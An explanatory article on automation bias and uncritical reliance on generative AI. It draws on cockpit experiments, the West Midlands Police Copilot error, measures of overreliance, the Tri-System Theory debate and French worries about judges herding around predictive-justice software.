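# Automation bias and uncritical reliance on generative AI

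## What automation bias is and how reliance is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output as a substitute for looking and thinking for oneself. The output may be an alarm, a diagnosis or a recommended action. With generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that compose text or images on request), it may also be a page of prose on almost any subject. Psychologists who studied airline cockpits introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites evidence of it from radiology, the reading of electrocardiograms and missile defence.

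A British police report from October 2025 contains a plain example. West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, had to advise the city's safety advisory group on a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Officers wrote that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated for the Home Secretary. Cooke (2026) reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that, according to one interviewee, the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had told MPs that the force did not use AI and that officers had "basically googled" the fixture. Commsrisk's *When Hallucinogenic AI Costs You Your Job* quotes both the denial and the chief constable's letter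 of 14 January 2026 retracting it.

Checking would have been easy. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, pointed out to MPs that West Ham had played Olympiacos of Greece that day. He also said that officers writing a proper intelligence report would have asked the Metropolitan Police how the visiting fans had behaved in London, which would have exposed the error at once.

By Cooke's chronology, the advisory group had already advised against any away tickets on 16 October, eight days before it received the report containing the invented match. Some coverage, including Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, nonetheless ties that match to the decision to bar Maccabi's fans. Cooke's preliminary view was that the force showed confirmation bias, because it expected trouble from these fans and overstated the evidence for it. That is compatible with automation bias, since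 people are less likely to check a made-up match that supports their argument.

### What counts as automation bias

Researchers divide automation bias errors into commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system, as the police did with the West Ham fixture. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading visibly differs from the flight plan.

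Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their co-workers defined automation bias in 1998 as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition depends on contrary evidence being available, because a person can only be faulted for not seeking information if there was some to find. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction therefore shows automation bias if the instruments contradict it, but is only unlucky if nothing does. Jovchevski and colleagues later distinguished weak automation bias, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway.

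Weak automation bias is close to complacency, which is too little monitoring of a system that one is supposed to watch. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both and reported that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Complacency describes where attention goes, whereas automation bias shows up in a decision. An operator can therefore be complacent for years without making an error if the machine works, while someone who reads the contrary evidence carefully and still defers to the machine has not been complacent.

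Researchers disagree about whether errors made under an excessive workload count as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues would not use the term where an operator had an unreasonable workload and no real chance to check, yet the research they draw on lists workload and time pressure among the factors that strengthen or weaken the bias. The exclusion makes sense for assigning blame, but it is awkward for measurement because the data look the same whether a clerk passes a wrong answer because of overwork or carelessness.

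Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Intentions and circumstances affect whether trust leads to reliance, so operators may trust a system but not use it because they have no time to switch it on. They call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, trust that falls short of them distrust, and trust that matches them calibrated trust. A questionnaire can measure any of these, but it cannot show what people will do when the system gives a wrong answer.

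People also rely on algorithms too little. In algorithm aversion, people discount or avoid an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it clearly outperforms them. The same person may show both automation bias and algorithm aversion with different tools, or with the same tool at different times, so a finding of automation bias in one setting doesn't show that people trust machines too much in general.

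### Origins in the cockpit

By the early 1990s, computers were taking over much of the monitoring in airliners, largely to reduce human error. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots in a simulated engine fire a checklist with incorrect advice to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots with an automated checklist followed the advice, compared with a quarter of those with a traditional one.

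Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes later simulator trials in which the cockpit display told airline pilots of an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, then answered on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots explaining their decisions were also likely to "remember" confirming cues that had not been present. Asking people afterwards is therefore a poor way to find out whether they checked.

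In 1997, Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Victor Riley, an engineer at Honeywell, called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse". They traced disuse mostly to false alarms, which designers make more likely when they ignore how rare the event in question is. If an event almost never happens, even a small false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false, and people learn to ignore them. They used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a function without regard for how it affects the people left to supervise it.

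None of this had settled whether automation caused the missed events, because people also miss events without computers. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, therefore compared the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka describes the design most fully in *Automation*, a report to NASA on an experiment that matches the published one in set-up and numbers.

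Eighty students each completed eight simulated flight trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students worked from the instruments alone. The other half also had an aid that displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the instruments were always accurate but the aid was not. The aid displayed no message for six events, and for six others it recommended a response that the instruments contradicted.

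Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). This is the experiment's main comparison, because the events, screen and workload were identical and only the aid differed. Aided students followed the six wrong recommendations 3.92 times on average (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The 65% figure is better known but is weaker evidence, because students without the aid received no recommendations and so can't serve as a comparison group.

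The published abstract's finding that unaided students outperformed aided ones holds only for the events on which the aid failed. In the NASA report, the aided students gave more correct responses across all 100 events, 88.7 against 83.7. They gave about 11 more than the unaided students on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If those rates held, the aid would have stopped improving the overall score once it failed on roughly one event in five. The rates might not hold, since people presumably adjust to a tool that fails that often. Still, the results show that people can do better on average with a tool and also overrely on it.

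The students did not overestimate the aid's accuracy either. It gave correct notice of 94% of events, and they estimated about 81%. They made these estimates after the session, when they had seen it fail, so they may have believed something different halfway through. Still, people who estimated that the aid was wrong nearly one time in five had followed most of its wrong recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that overreliance is just too much trust.

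A follow-up in the same NASA report tested whether the errors came from people working alone. Skitka assigned 144 students to fly alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no detectable difference to omission or commission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message or telling students they must check each one. Only training that explained both kinds of error in advance helped, and it reduced only commission errors, from an average of 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59.

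The participants were students working at desktop computers for course credit, with no aircraft at risk. The experiments show that an aid can cause people to miss things they would otherwise have caught, but the error rates should not be applied to real cockpits, let alone to office workers using chatbots.

### What changes with generative AI

The aid in Skitka's laboratory could display a few fixed messages, and the gauges that contradicted it were on the same screen. A chatbot accepts any question and returns an answer of any length, and the evidence that might contradict it is usually elsewhere, such as in a law library, a results archive or another police force's files. That evidence is available in the sense the definition requires, but someone has to leave the conversation to find it.

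The prose of a chatbot's answer does not help readers detect errors. Language models, the systems that underlie chatbots, produce fluent statements that neither their input nor the facts support, which researchers call hallucination (Liu and Gao, 2026, *Trusting the Tool*). The invented West Ham match came with a competition, a stage of that competition and a date. A faulty gauge may flicker or disagree with the one beside it, but a false sentence in a well-written paragraph looks the same as a true one. Such errors can also have legal consequences. *Lawyer Files ChatGPT’s False Claims in Murder Appeal* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a New Mexico lawyer was held in contempt and sanctioned $5,000 after filing false claims generated by ChatGPT.

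Chatbots also readily attach explanations to their answers, which may make the answers harder for readers to judge. Liu and Gao, summing up earlier experiments, write that explanations can increase overreliance but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. How far the older findings still apply is partly an open question. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies because they judged that research on the bias in modern AI-driven workplaces remained limited.

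Open-ended output also makes reliance harder to measure. Unlike an engine-fire warning, which is either right or wrong, a two-page memo may contain forty correct statements and one false one, and its reader may keep half of it. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, which makes reliance easier to measure but leaves out much of what people use chatbots for.

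### Measuring reliance

When the correct answers are known, every case in which a person receives advice falls into one of four categories. In a hypothetical example, a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI system that is right on 80 of them.

| | Person followed the advice | Person overrode the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 76 (appropriate reliance) | 4 (underreliance) | 80 |
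| Advice wrong | 14 (overreliance) | 6 (appropriate reliance) | 20 |

Overreliance is following the system in cases where it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it in cases where it is right. Appropriate reliance covers both of the other cells. Each rate takes its own row as the denominator:

Overreliance rate = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice = 14 / 20 = 70%

Underreliance rate = right advice overridden / all right advice = 4 / 80 = 5%

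Commission errors belong in the overreliance cell. Omission errors do too if the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing is wrong, in which case Skitka's 65% and 41% are both overreliance rates. The same 14 errors are 70% of the cases with wrong advice but 14% of all cases, so a summary that confuses the two rates can make a problem look five times larger or smaller.

The table does not show influence. Someone who would have made the same mistake unaided lands in the overreliance cell without having relied on anything. Skitka and colleagues dealt with this through a control group that had no aid. The alternative is to ask each person twice, before and after the advice, and count the changes:

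Switch rate = changes to the system's answer / cases in which the first answer differed from it

Suppose our invented person, answering alone, was right on 75 questions and disagreed with the AI on 35. The AI was right in 20 of those 35 cases, and the person switched to its answer in 16 of them. The AI was wrong in the other 15, and the person switched in 9. The switch rate is therefore 25 / 35, or 71%. In 5 of the 14 overreliance cases the person had the wrong answer from the start, so wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in the other 9. Medical researchers call such a case a negative consultation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, use it as their measure of automation bias among pathologists.

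Asking people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's may reduce the overreliance it is meant to measure, because making people commit to an answer first is a known way to reduce overreliance. Rosbach and colleagues put two weeks between the unaided and aided rounds. That weakens the memory of the first answer, but it adds the ordinary variation between two judgements by the same person.

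For answers that are numbers, such as a price or the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, people seldom switch outright. They move part of the way. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI system suggests 60% and the final estimate is 50%, the weight is 10 / 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person did not change their estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the advice in full. A final estimate of 35% gives −0.25, a move away from the advice, and values above 1 mean that the person overshot it. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If the two are close, small changes can produce large weights. For example, a first estimate of 40%, advice of 41% and a final estimate of 43% give a weight of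 3, although the estimate moved only 3 percentage points.

Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues caution that this can distort the average. Another version of the measure divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always stays between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction, so the pathologist who moved away from the advice, from 40 to 35, would score 0.17, the same as someone mildly persuaded by it.

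Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way. Moving halfway is generally sensible when the advice is well-meant and independent of one's own estimate. These percentages alone can't show overreliance, because the formula doesn't include the true value. For example, moving from 40 to 50 brings an estimate closer to a true value of 58 but further from a true value of 42.

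The simple agreement rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it has the same defect. The invented person followed the AI in 90 cases out of 100. A second invented person uses a better system, which is right on 95 questions out of 100. This person follows 90 of its correct answers, overrides the other 5, and rejects all 5 of its errors. Agreement is again 90% and the underreliance rate is still about 5%, but the overreliance rate is zero instead of 70%.

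The rate at which a person agrees with an AI system can be interpreted only if we know how often the system is right. If it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the person agrees with it on 90, the person has accepted at least 10 wrong answers. Without the accuracy figure, 90% agreement could come from a careful expert using an excellent tool or from someone who clicks "accept" nine times out of ten without reading. An organisation that logs only how often its staff accept the AI's drafts cannot tell whether they are reviewing them carefully until someone checks a sample of the drafts against the facts.

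## Why people accept a machine's answer without checking it

Psychologists have usually explained automation bias in one of three ways: people want to save mental effort, they treat the machine as an authority, or they feel that it shares responsibility for the outcome. Parasuraman and Manzey added an explanation based on attention. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same person at the same time, but they lead to different predictions about when people will check, so evidence can support or weaken each one.

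### Effort, authority and responsibility

Psychologists call people "cognitive misers" because they tend to avoid hard thinking when there is an easier route to an answer. If saving effort is the main reason for automation bias, people should check less when they are short of time or the material is difficult, and more when a check takes only a glance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that several governments commissioned, lists the preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of the bias. But saving effort can't be the only reason. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator had the contrary readings in front of them, and shutting down an engine takes more effort than leaving it running.

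*Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) found that military pilots preferred information from a human to information from an equally reliable AI-based aid. We would expect the opposite if people followed machines because they regard them as authorities. In a simulated ground-attack mission, 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots chose between the two sources, whose reliability the experimenters had set in advance at levels from 20% to 90%. Both groups preferred the human at equal reliability, and the experienced pilots did so more strongly.

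This finding is evidence against the authority explanation, but it doesn't refute it. The pilots were choosing between two advisers, whereas someone using a chatbot usually chooses between its answer and doing the work alone. A person can prefer a human colleague and still accept the machine's answer when no colleague is around. Marchand and colleagues also describe an experiment by Merritt and colleagues in which participants first favoured the automated aid, then moved towards the human one as they gained experience of both. Perhaps people credit machines with authority at first, then with less once they can compare them with humans.

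The responsibility explanation comes from research on groups, whose members often put in less effort than they would alone. If people treat a machine as a teammate, they may leave part of the checking to it. They should then check more when they alone must answer for the result. Skitka's comparison of solo and paired crews doesn't help much to test this, because a second person might make each crew member less careful but also add a second pair of eyes, and the two effects could cancel out. Bertolucci (2025) applies the idea to management in *Quand l'IA active les biais et la déresponsabilisation des décideurs*, arguing from a literature review that AI can turn managers into passive validators even when their organisation presents it as only a decision aid.

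### Attention

All three explanations involve some attitude towards the machine or the work, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that attention also plays a central part. People with several tasks give more attention to the ones no machine is handling. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but it produces errors even in people who know that the machine is fallible. It would explain why Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong recommendations without overestimating its accuracy.

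The habit of not checking a machine reinforces itself. While the machine works, giving it less attention has no bad consequences, so people gradually give it even less. Noticing an error makes them attentive again, but an error they miss seems like another success and strengthens the habit.

On this account, people may also look at contrary evidence without taking it in, so records of where they looked or clicked can't prove that they checked. The errors should be most common among people who handle several tasks at once while using a machine that has worked well for a long time. These conditions are more typical of a cockpit or control room than of asking a chatbot one question and reading the reply, but they may also apply to office workers who review AI drafts between emails.

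### Fluent and confident answers

People can't check everything, so they check when they feel doubt, and fluent prose with no hedging makes them feel less of it. Fluency is a fair guide to what human speakers know, because people who don't know a subject tend to slow down, qualify what they say or admit that they are unsure. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the psychologist Steven Shaw says that AI "carries few markers of doubt" and rarely says that a subject is outside its area. A chatbot's false statements read as smoothly as its true ones, so fluency is a much less useful guide to whether its answers are correct.

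Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose that people use AI uncritically partly because they take fluent, confident answers as authoritative, which weakens the inner signals that would normally prompt them to think again. If so, hesitant, clumsy or surprising answers should get more scrutiny. Their experiments did not test this prediction. They varied whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong, but the wrong answers always came in a confident tone with a short rationale, so there were no hesitant wrong answers to compare.

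*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) offers more direct evidence that people doubt less when they have AI advice. Participants who received it were less willing to admit that they did not know the answer, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned a reward. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, and they point out that the size of the effect is unknown for an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, answering instead of saying "I don't know" would often be the correct decision.

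### Tri-System Theory

Shaw and Gideon Nave, both at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, recently proposed a theory of why people accept a machine's answer without checking it. They start from the division of thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular. In the usual account, System 1 produces an answer first, and the person uses System 2 only if they notice a conflict or feel uncertain.

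Shaw and Nave object that this account places all thinking inside the brain. They add System 3, or artificial cognition, which is reasoning that a machine carries out and a person can call on at will. It is external to the nervous system, automated, data-driven (its quality depends on the data behind it) and dynamic (it responds to the user in real time). System 3 can enter before a person has thought at all, after a first intuition or during deliberation, and the theory mostly describes these routes.

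A small problem shows how they differ. A shop raises the price of a £100 coat by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. Does the coat cost £100 again? (It costs £96, because the cut applies to £120.)

| Route | Sequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 → answer | "Yes, the two changes cancel out" |
| Deliberation | System 1 → doubt → System 2 → answer | Notices that the cut applies to £120 and works out £96 |
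| Cognitive offloading | System 1 or 2 → System 3 → System 1 or 2 → answer | Sees what to calculate, has a chatbot multiply 120 by 0.8 and compares the result with £100 |
| Cognitive surrender | Brief System 1 → System 3 → answer | Reads the question, gives all of it to the chatbot and copies the reply |
| Autopilot | System 3 → answer | Pastes in the question unread and copies the reply |
| Hybrid routes | For example, System 3 → System 2 → answer | Gets the chatbot's reply first, then verifies it on paper |

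The most important distinction is between cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender, which can involve the same tool and produce the same answer. In offloading, a person hands over a defined piece of work but stays in charge of the reasoning. Nave's example is using a calculator for arithmetic. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and, according to Nave, without recognising that they have handed over the decision.

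Shaw and Nave expect people to be more likely to surrender to AI under time pressure, on complex tasks, and when they know little about the subject, trust AI or prefer to avoid mental effort. They also expect people who surrender to be about as accurate as the AI they use, since they don't correct its mistakes. In their experiments, participants' accuracy did rise when the chatbot was right and fall when it was wrong.

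Shaw and Nave's experiments could not show how participants reached their answers. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who followed it were counted as surrendering, and those who rejected its answer and answered correctly were counted as offloading. But a participant who followed a wrong answer might have read the chatbot's rationale carefully and found it convincing. Another might have copied a correct answer without thinking, which is surrender by definition but was not counted because the categories cover only trials where the chatbot was wrong.

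### A new theory or a new name

The obvious objection to the term "cognitive surrender" is that psychologists already had one, "automation bias". Shimabukuro (2026), an editor who criticized the theory in a blog post written with help from the AI model Claude, calls the distinction between the two "asserted rather than demonstrated". Shimabukuro argues that Shaw and Nave never use System 3 to make a prediction that doesn't also follow from automation bias. A blog post co-written with an AI doesn't have much authority, but the argument is worth answering.

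Shaw and Nave write that automation bias concerns specific errors of omission or commission, whereas cognitive surrender is "a broader disposition of epistemic dependence" in which people stop deliberating altogether. They also claim to go further by modelling how people decide, moment by moment, whether to delegate to a machine, trust it or override it.

This reply is only partly convincing. Mosier and Skitka's definition already covered how people handle information as well as the resulting errors. The experiments also didn't compare AI with a human adviser or a printed answer sheet. Any source that people consulted and believed would have raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong, so the pattern can't show that AI forms a third system of thought. Even the numbering has precedents. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder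 When You Think*, the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence described a "System Zero" a decade ago, and a team that includes Giuseppe Riva has since proposed a "System 0".

The theory does add a useful prediction for cases where the AI's answer is correct. Research on automation bias counts errors, so it misses a student who copies a correct solution. If that student has surrendered the reasoning, though, they should do worse later when they have to solve a similar problem alone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained. The researchers interpret this as surrender on a large scale, and contrast it with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which improved efficiency without the same loss. The prediction still doesn't require a third system, since students who copy from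 a friend don't learn much either.

### Checking as a decision

So far a missing check has looked like a lapse. But checking takes time, and sometimes it isn't worth it. A check pays when:

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss > cost of checking

Suppose an office worker uses a chatbot to draft replies to customers' questions about their bills. A wrong reply costs the firm £300. A check costs £5 of the worker's time and catches 60% of wrong replies. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, each check saves an average of 0.20 × 0.60 × £300, or £36. The table shows what happens over 1,000 replies if the worker checks only when the average saving is more than £5.

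| Error rate | Average saving per check | Worth £5? | Wrong drafts | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £36.00 | Yes | 200 | 80 |
| 5% | £9.00 | Yes | 50 | 20 |
| 1% | £1.80 | No | 10 | 10 |

The best chatbot still leads to the fewest wrong replies, but any error it makes is certain to reach a customer, while an error by either of the worse ones has a 40% chance of doing so. In this example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 2.8%, so the worker can stop checking without having become careless.

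A better model can lead to more errors reaching customers if errors become too rare for checking to be worth its cost. At an error rate of 3%, the worker checks all 1,000 drafts and misses 12 of the 30 wrong ones. At 2.5%, the worker stops checking, and all 25 wrong drafts go out. The firm's total cost for checks and mistakes still falls from £8,600 to £7,500, but its customers receive about twice as many wrong replies.

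The chance of catching an error is also likely to fall as models improve, because the most obvious mistakes disappear first. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The weaker agents made some mistakes that an expert would easily spot, such as applying five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the problems when it had web access, made subtler ones. It once used initial data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the question. If the office worker could catch only 20% of the chatbot's errors instead of 60%, a check at the 5% error rate would save £3 and no longer be worth making.

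Slides on a NASA training site describe a similar trade-off for automation in general, where a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a wrong reply costs the firm £300 but the worker only £20, and the worker has to check in unpaid time worth £5. Even at an error rate of 20%, a check saves the worker only £2.40 on average, which is less than the time is worth. Skipping it is therefore rational for the worker, even though it is bad for the firm, and to an observer it looks the same as automation bias.

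### When deference is reasonable

Models are now often better than the people who would check them. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had got several more wrong, but when they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected one in every such case.

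Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They asked physicists to review existing test questions for which graders had marked every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. On three tests that drew on public material, the physicists found the model at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. In the rest, the question or the official answer was defective, or the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The review could not have found wrong answers that matched a wrong answer key, so it probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat.

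The formula above assumes that checking never does harm, but such cases show that it can. Suppose the office worker wrongly "corrects" 2% of the chatbot's good drafts, and each of these mistakes costs £300. At an error rate of 1%, checking a draft saves £1.80 on average but adds 0.99 × 0.02 × £300, or £5.94, in new mistakes, so it would lose money even if it took no time.

Checking answers to hard problems can also be very expensive. A typical problem in the physics collection would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. If that day costs $1,000, 2% of the AI's answers are wrong, and repeating the work would catch half of those errors, then a check is worth the expense only when a wrong answer would cost more than $100,000.

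Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal.

None of this justifies trusting AI in general. On the same 50 problems, with the same web access, the weakest agent solved only 21. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra itself failed on four, including two that it wrongly rejected as impossible. All 50 problems also had definite answers, which many requests to a chatbot do not. Results vary even on physics questions. GPT-5.6 Sol got about a fifth of its answers wrong on one expert-written set, even after Ansari and colleagues had removed the faulty items. To defer reasonably, a person needs some evidence of how often the system is right on the kind of question being asked, and a few polished answers on other subjects are not enough.

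The overreliance rate can't separate reasonable deference from bias. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 99% of the time has an overreliance rate of 100%, because they accept all of its wrong answers too. Never checking may still be the best policy available. To tell deference from bias, we need to know whether the person would check differently if the facts changed. In the billing example, leaving a draft unchecked at a 1% error rate makes sense when a mistake costs £300, but not when it costs £50,000, because a check would then save £300 on average. A worker who treats both drafts alike is not taking the cost of a mistake into account.

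Contrary evidence should change behaviour even more. Suppose the customer's account record disagrees with 95% of the chatbot's wrong drafts and with 1% of its correct ones. If the worker sees a disagreement, the chance that the draft is wrong is no longer 1%:

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 49%

A £5 check now saves about £88 on average. It can therefore be reasonable not to look for contrary evidence when a system has a good record, but it is almost never reasonable to ignore that evidence after seeing it.

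People who never check a model's answers can't find out that it has become worse, or that their questions have moved into an area where it was never good. Some checks are worth making for that reason alone, even if they take more effort than they save at the time.

All of these adjustments require people to notice that they are deferring, and Shaw and Nave worry that users may not know when or why they have done so. The West Midlands officers who took a fixture from Copilot did not weigh its likely accuracy against the effort of checking. Checking was so easy that they should have done it however they weighed the two.

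## The French notion of effet moutonnier, or following the herd

When many people use the same tool, their decisions may grow alike. French lawyers were worrying about this years before ChatGPT appeared. *Effet moutonnier*, literally "sheep effect", means that people align their decisions with those of others, or with a tool that summarises those decisions. Lawyers use the idea in a debate about *justice prédictive* ("predictive justice"), the usual French name for software that estimates how courts will decide a case.

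### Forecasts that make themselves true

A French law of October 2016 provided for the free public release of court decisions. Until then, very few were online. G'sell (2018), in *L'automatisation des décisions de justice, jusqu'où ?*, cites a figure of less than 1% for trial and appeal courts, and French courts produced about four million decisions in 2016. Start-ups and legal publishers built software to search and analyse the decisions.

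Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025), in *Droit et intelligence artificielle*, describe what the tools do. Some find past decisions that match a question asked in ordinary language. Others calculate averages, medians and ranges for comparable cases, and a few model a set of "virtual judges" to produce a spread of possible outcomes. Most of the worry about herding concerns the averages, because a judge who must decide what one spouse owes the other after a divorce can look up what colleagues usually award.

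Antoine Garapon, a former judge, and Bruno Dondero, a law professor, both published warnings in 2017. According to Rouvière (2017), in *La justice prédictive, version moderne de la boule de cristal*, Dondero feared that judges would show less initiative and start to think alike, while Garapon expected more pressure on judges and rulings that repeat themselves without renewal. Garapon called this mechanism "performativity". *La justice prédictive* (2018), a study note from CNFPT, the body that trains French local government staff, quotes his explanation that the norm "brings about what it states". The note also mentions "moutonnier" (sheep-like) behaviour among legal practitioners, but adds that it is hard to tell how real this behaviour is.

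If the software shows that 80% of judges refuse a certain kind of claim, a judge who is unsure may refuse it too. That refusal then enters the database and slightly increases the majority that the next judge sees. After a few years, the software's forecasts may be very accurate partly because judges have followed them.

Hyde and colleagues collect several versions of this fear. The legal scholar Lebreton-Derrien describes judges who censor themselves out of guilt or fear of falling outside the norm. Another, Mouriesse, expects judges to reject new solutions simply because the percentage on the other side is overwhelming. G'sell asks whether French law would drift towards a system of precedent. This would be a large change, because French judges apply general rules from legal codes, and one court's ruling doesn't bind later courts as it can in England or the United States.

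How far a forecast makes itself true depends on how much weight judges give it. Suppose that judges used to award an average of €10,000 in some type of case, and that rising prices now justify €12,000. The software still shows last year's average. If every judge moves a share *w* of the way from their own figure to the displayed one, then:

average award = (1 − w) × €12,000 + w × displayed average

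| Weight given to the software (w) | Average award, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | €11,400 | €11,820 | €11,995 |
| 0.9 | €10,200 | €10,380 | €10,819 |
| 1 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

In the research mentioned earlier, people give advice an average weight of about 0.3. If judges give the displayed average that weight, awards catch up with prices almost completely in two years. With a weight of 0.9, awards close less than half the gap in five years, and they stop adjusting entirely only if judges copy the displayed average exactly. Real databases also contain decisions from before last year, which would slow the adjustment further.

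Judges' awards become more alike well before the law stops changing. If two judges would have awarded €9,000 and €15,000 on their own, giving the forecast a weight of 0.3 narrows the €6,000 gap between them to €4,200 in the first year, and a weight of 0.9 narrows it to €600. Convergence in awards would therefore not show that the forecast is self-fulfilling, at least not to the extent that Garapon feared.

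### Doubts about the fear

Thierry Kirat, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS, thinks the danger to French case law is small. Kirat (2021), in *Justice prédictive ou legal analytics ?*, distinguishes case law in the strict sense, which interprets legal rules, from routine decisions about facts and amounts. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal matters, controls how those rules are interpreted. The software mostly estimates amounts and handles legal arguments badly, so Kirat compares it to a *barème*, a scale of standard awards, and concludes that it does not affect case law in the strict sense. CNFPT also reports his view that a "jurisprudence of precedent" is unlikely to take hold.

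This answers G'sell's question about precedent well, but it leaves much of the herding problem unsolved. The software is best at forecasting amounts, and by Kirat's own account, trial judges have sovereign power over these and the Cour de cassation does not review them. If judges drifted towards an average that was too low, the court would not correct them.

Rouvière objects that a computer's ability to produce statistics gives nobody a reason to obey them. The statistics may also mean little. If courts rejected 80% of a type of claim because the facts didn't meet the legal conditions, that figure is useless to a judge whose case does meet them. Rouvière concludes that only blind trust would be dangerous. That is sound advice for judges, but Skitka's students relied too much on their aid without trusting it blindly.

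Convergence may also be good, because two people with the same injury should receive similar compensation wherever they live. *Les juges et la justice prédictive* (2021) quotes Bruno Pireyre, a senior judge at the Cour de cassation, who doubted that ignorance of colleagues' rulings protects a judge's independence. The sociologist Benoit Bastard points out in CNRS Le Journal's *La justice à l'heure des algorithmes et du big data* that French justice was becoming standardised before the software arrived, for example through fixed fines and drink-driving penalties that rise with the driver's blood alcohol. *Les algorithmes rêvent-ils d'un droit factualisé ?* (Bordere, 2026) describes one academic objection to these tools as a defence against a threat that scholars perceive but have not demonstrated.

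### What judges did with the software

In 2017, two French courts of appeal tried a forecasting tool in civil cases for about three months. For *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019) interviewed four judges at one of the courts, about half of those who took part, and the person who ran the project for the software company. All four judges had tried the tool a few times and then lost interest. They found that it returned too many irrelevant decisions and did not let them search by the criteria they wanted.

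This looks like the opposite of herding, but when the judges first got the tool, several looked up their own decisions and compared them with the average. The project leader remembered one judge nudging another and telling her that she was below it, as predicted. All four judges mentioned such comparisons in their interviews. One thought the average might be harder to resist for lower-court judges, who handle many kinds of case, than for specialists on appeal.

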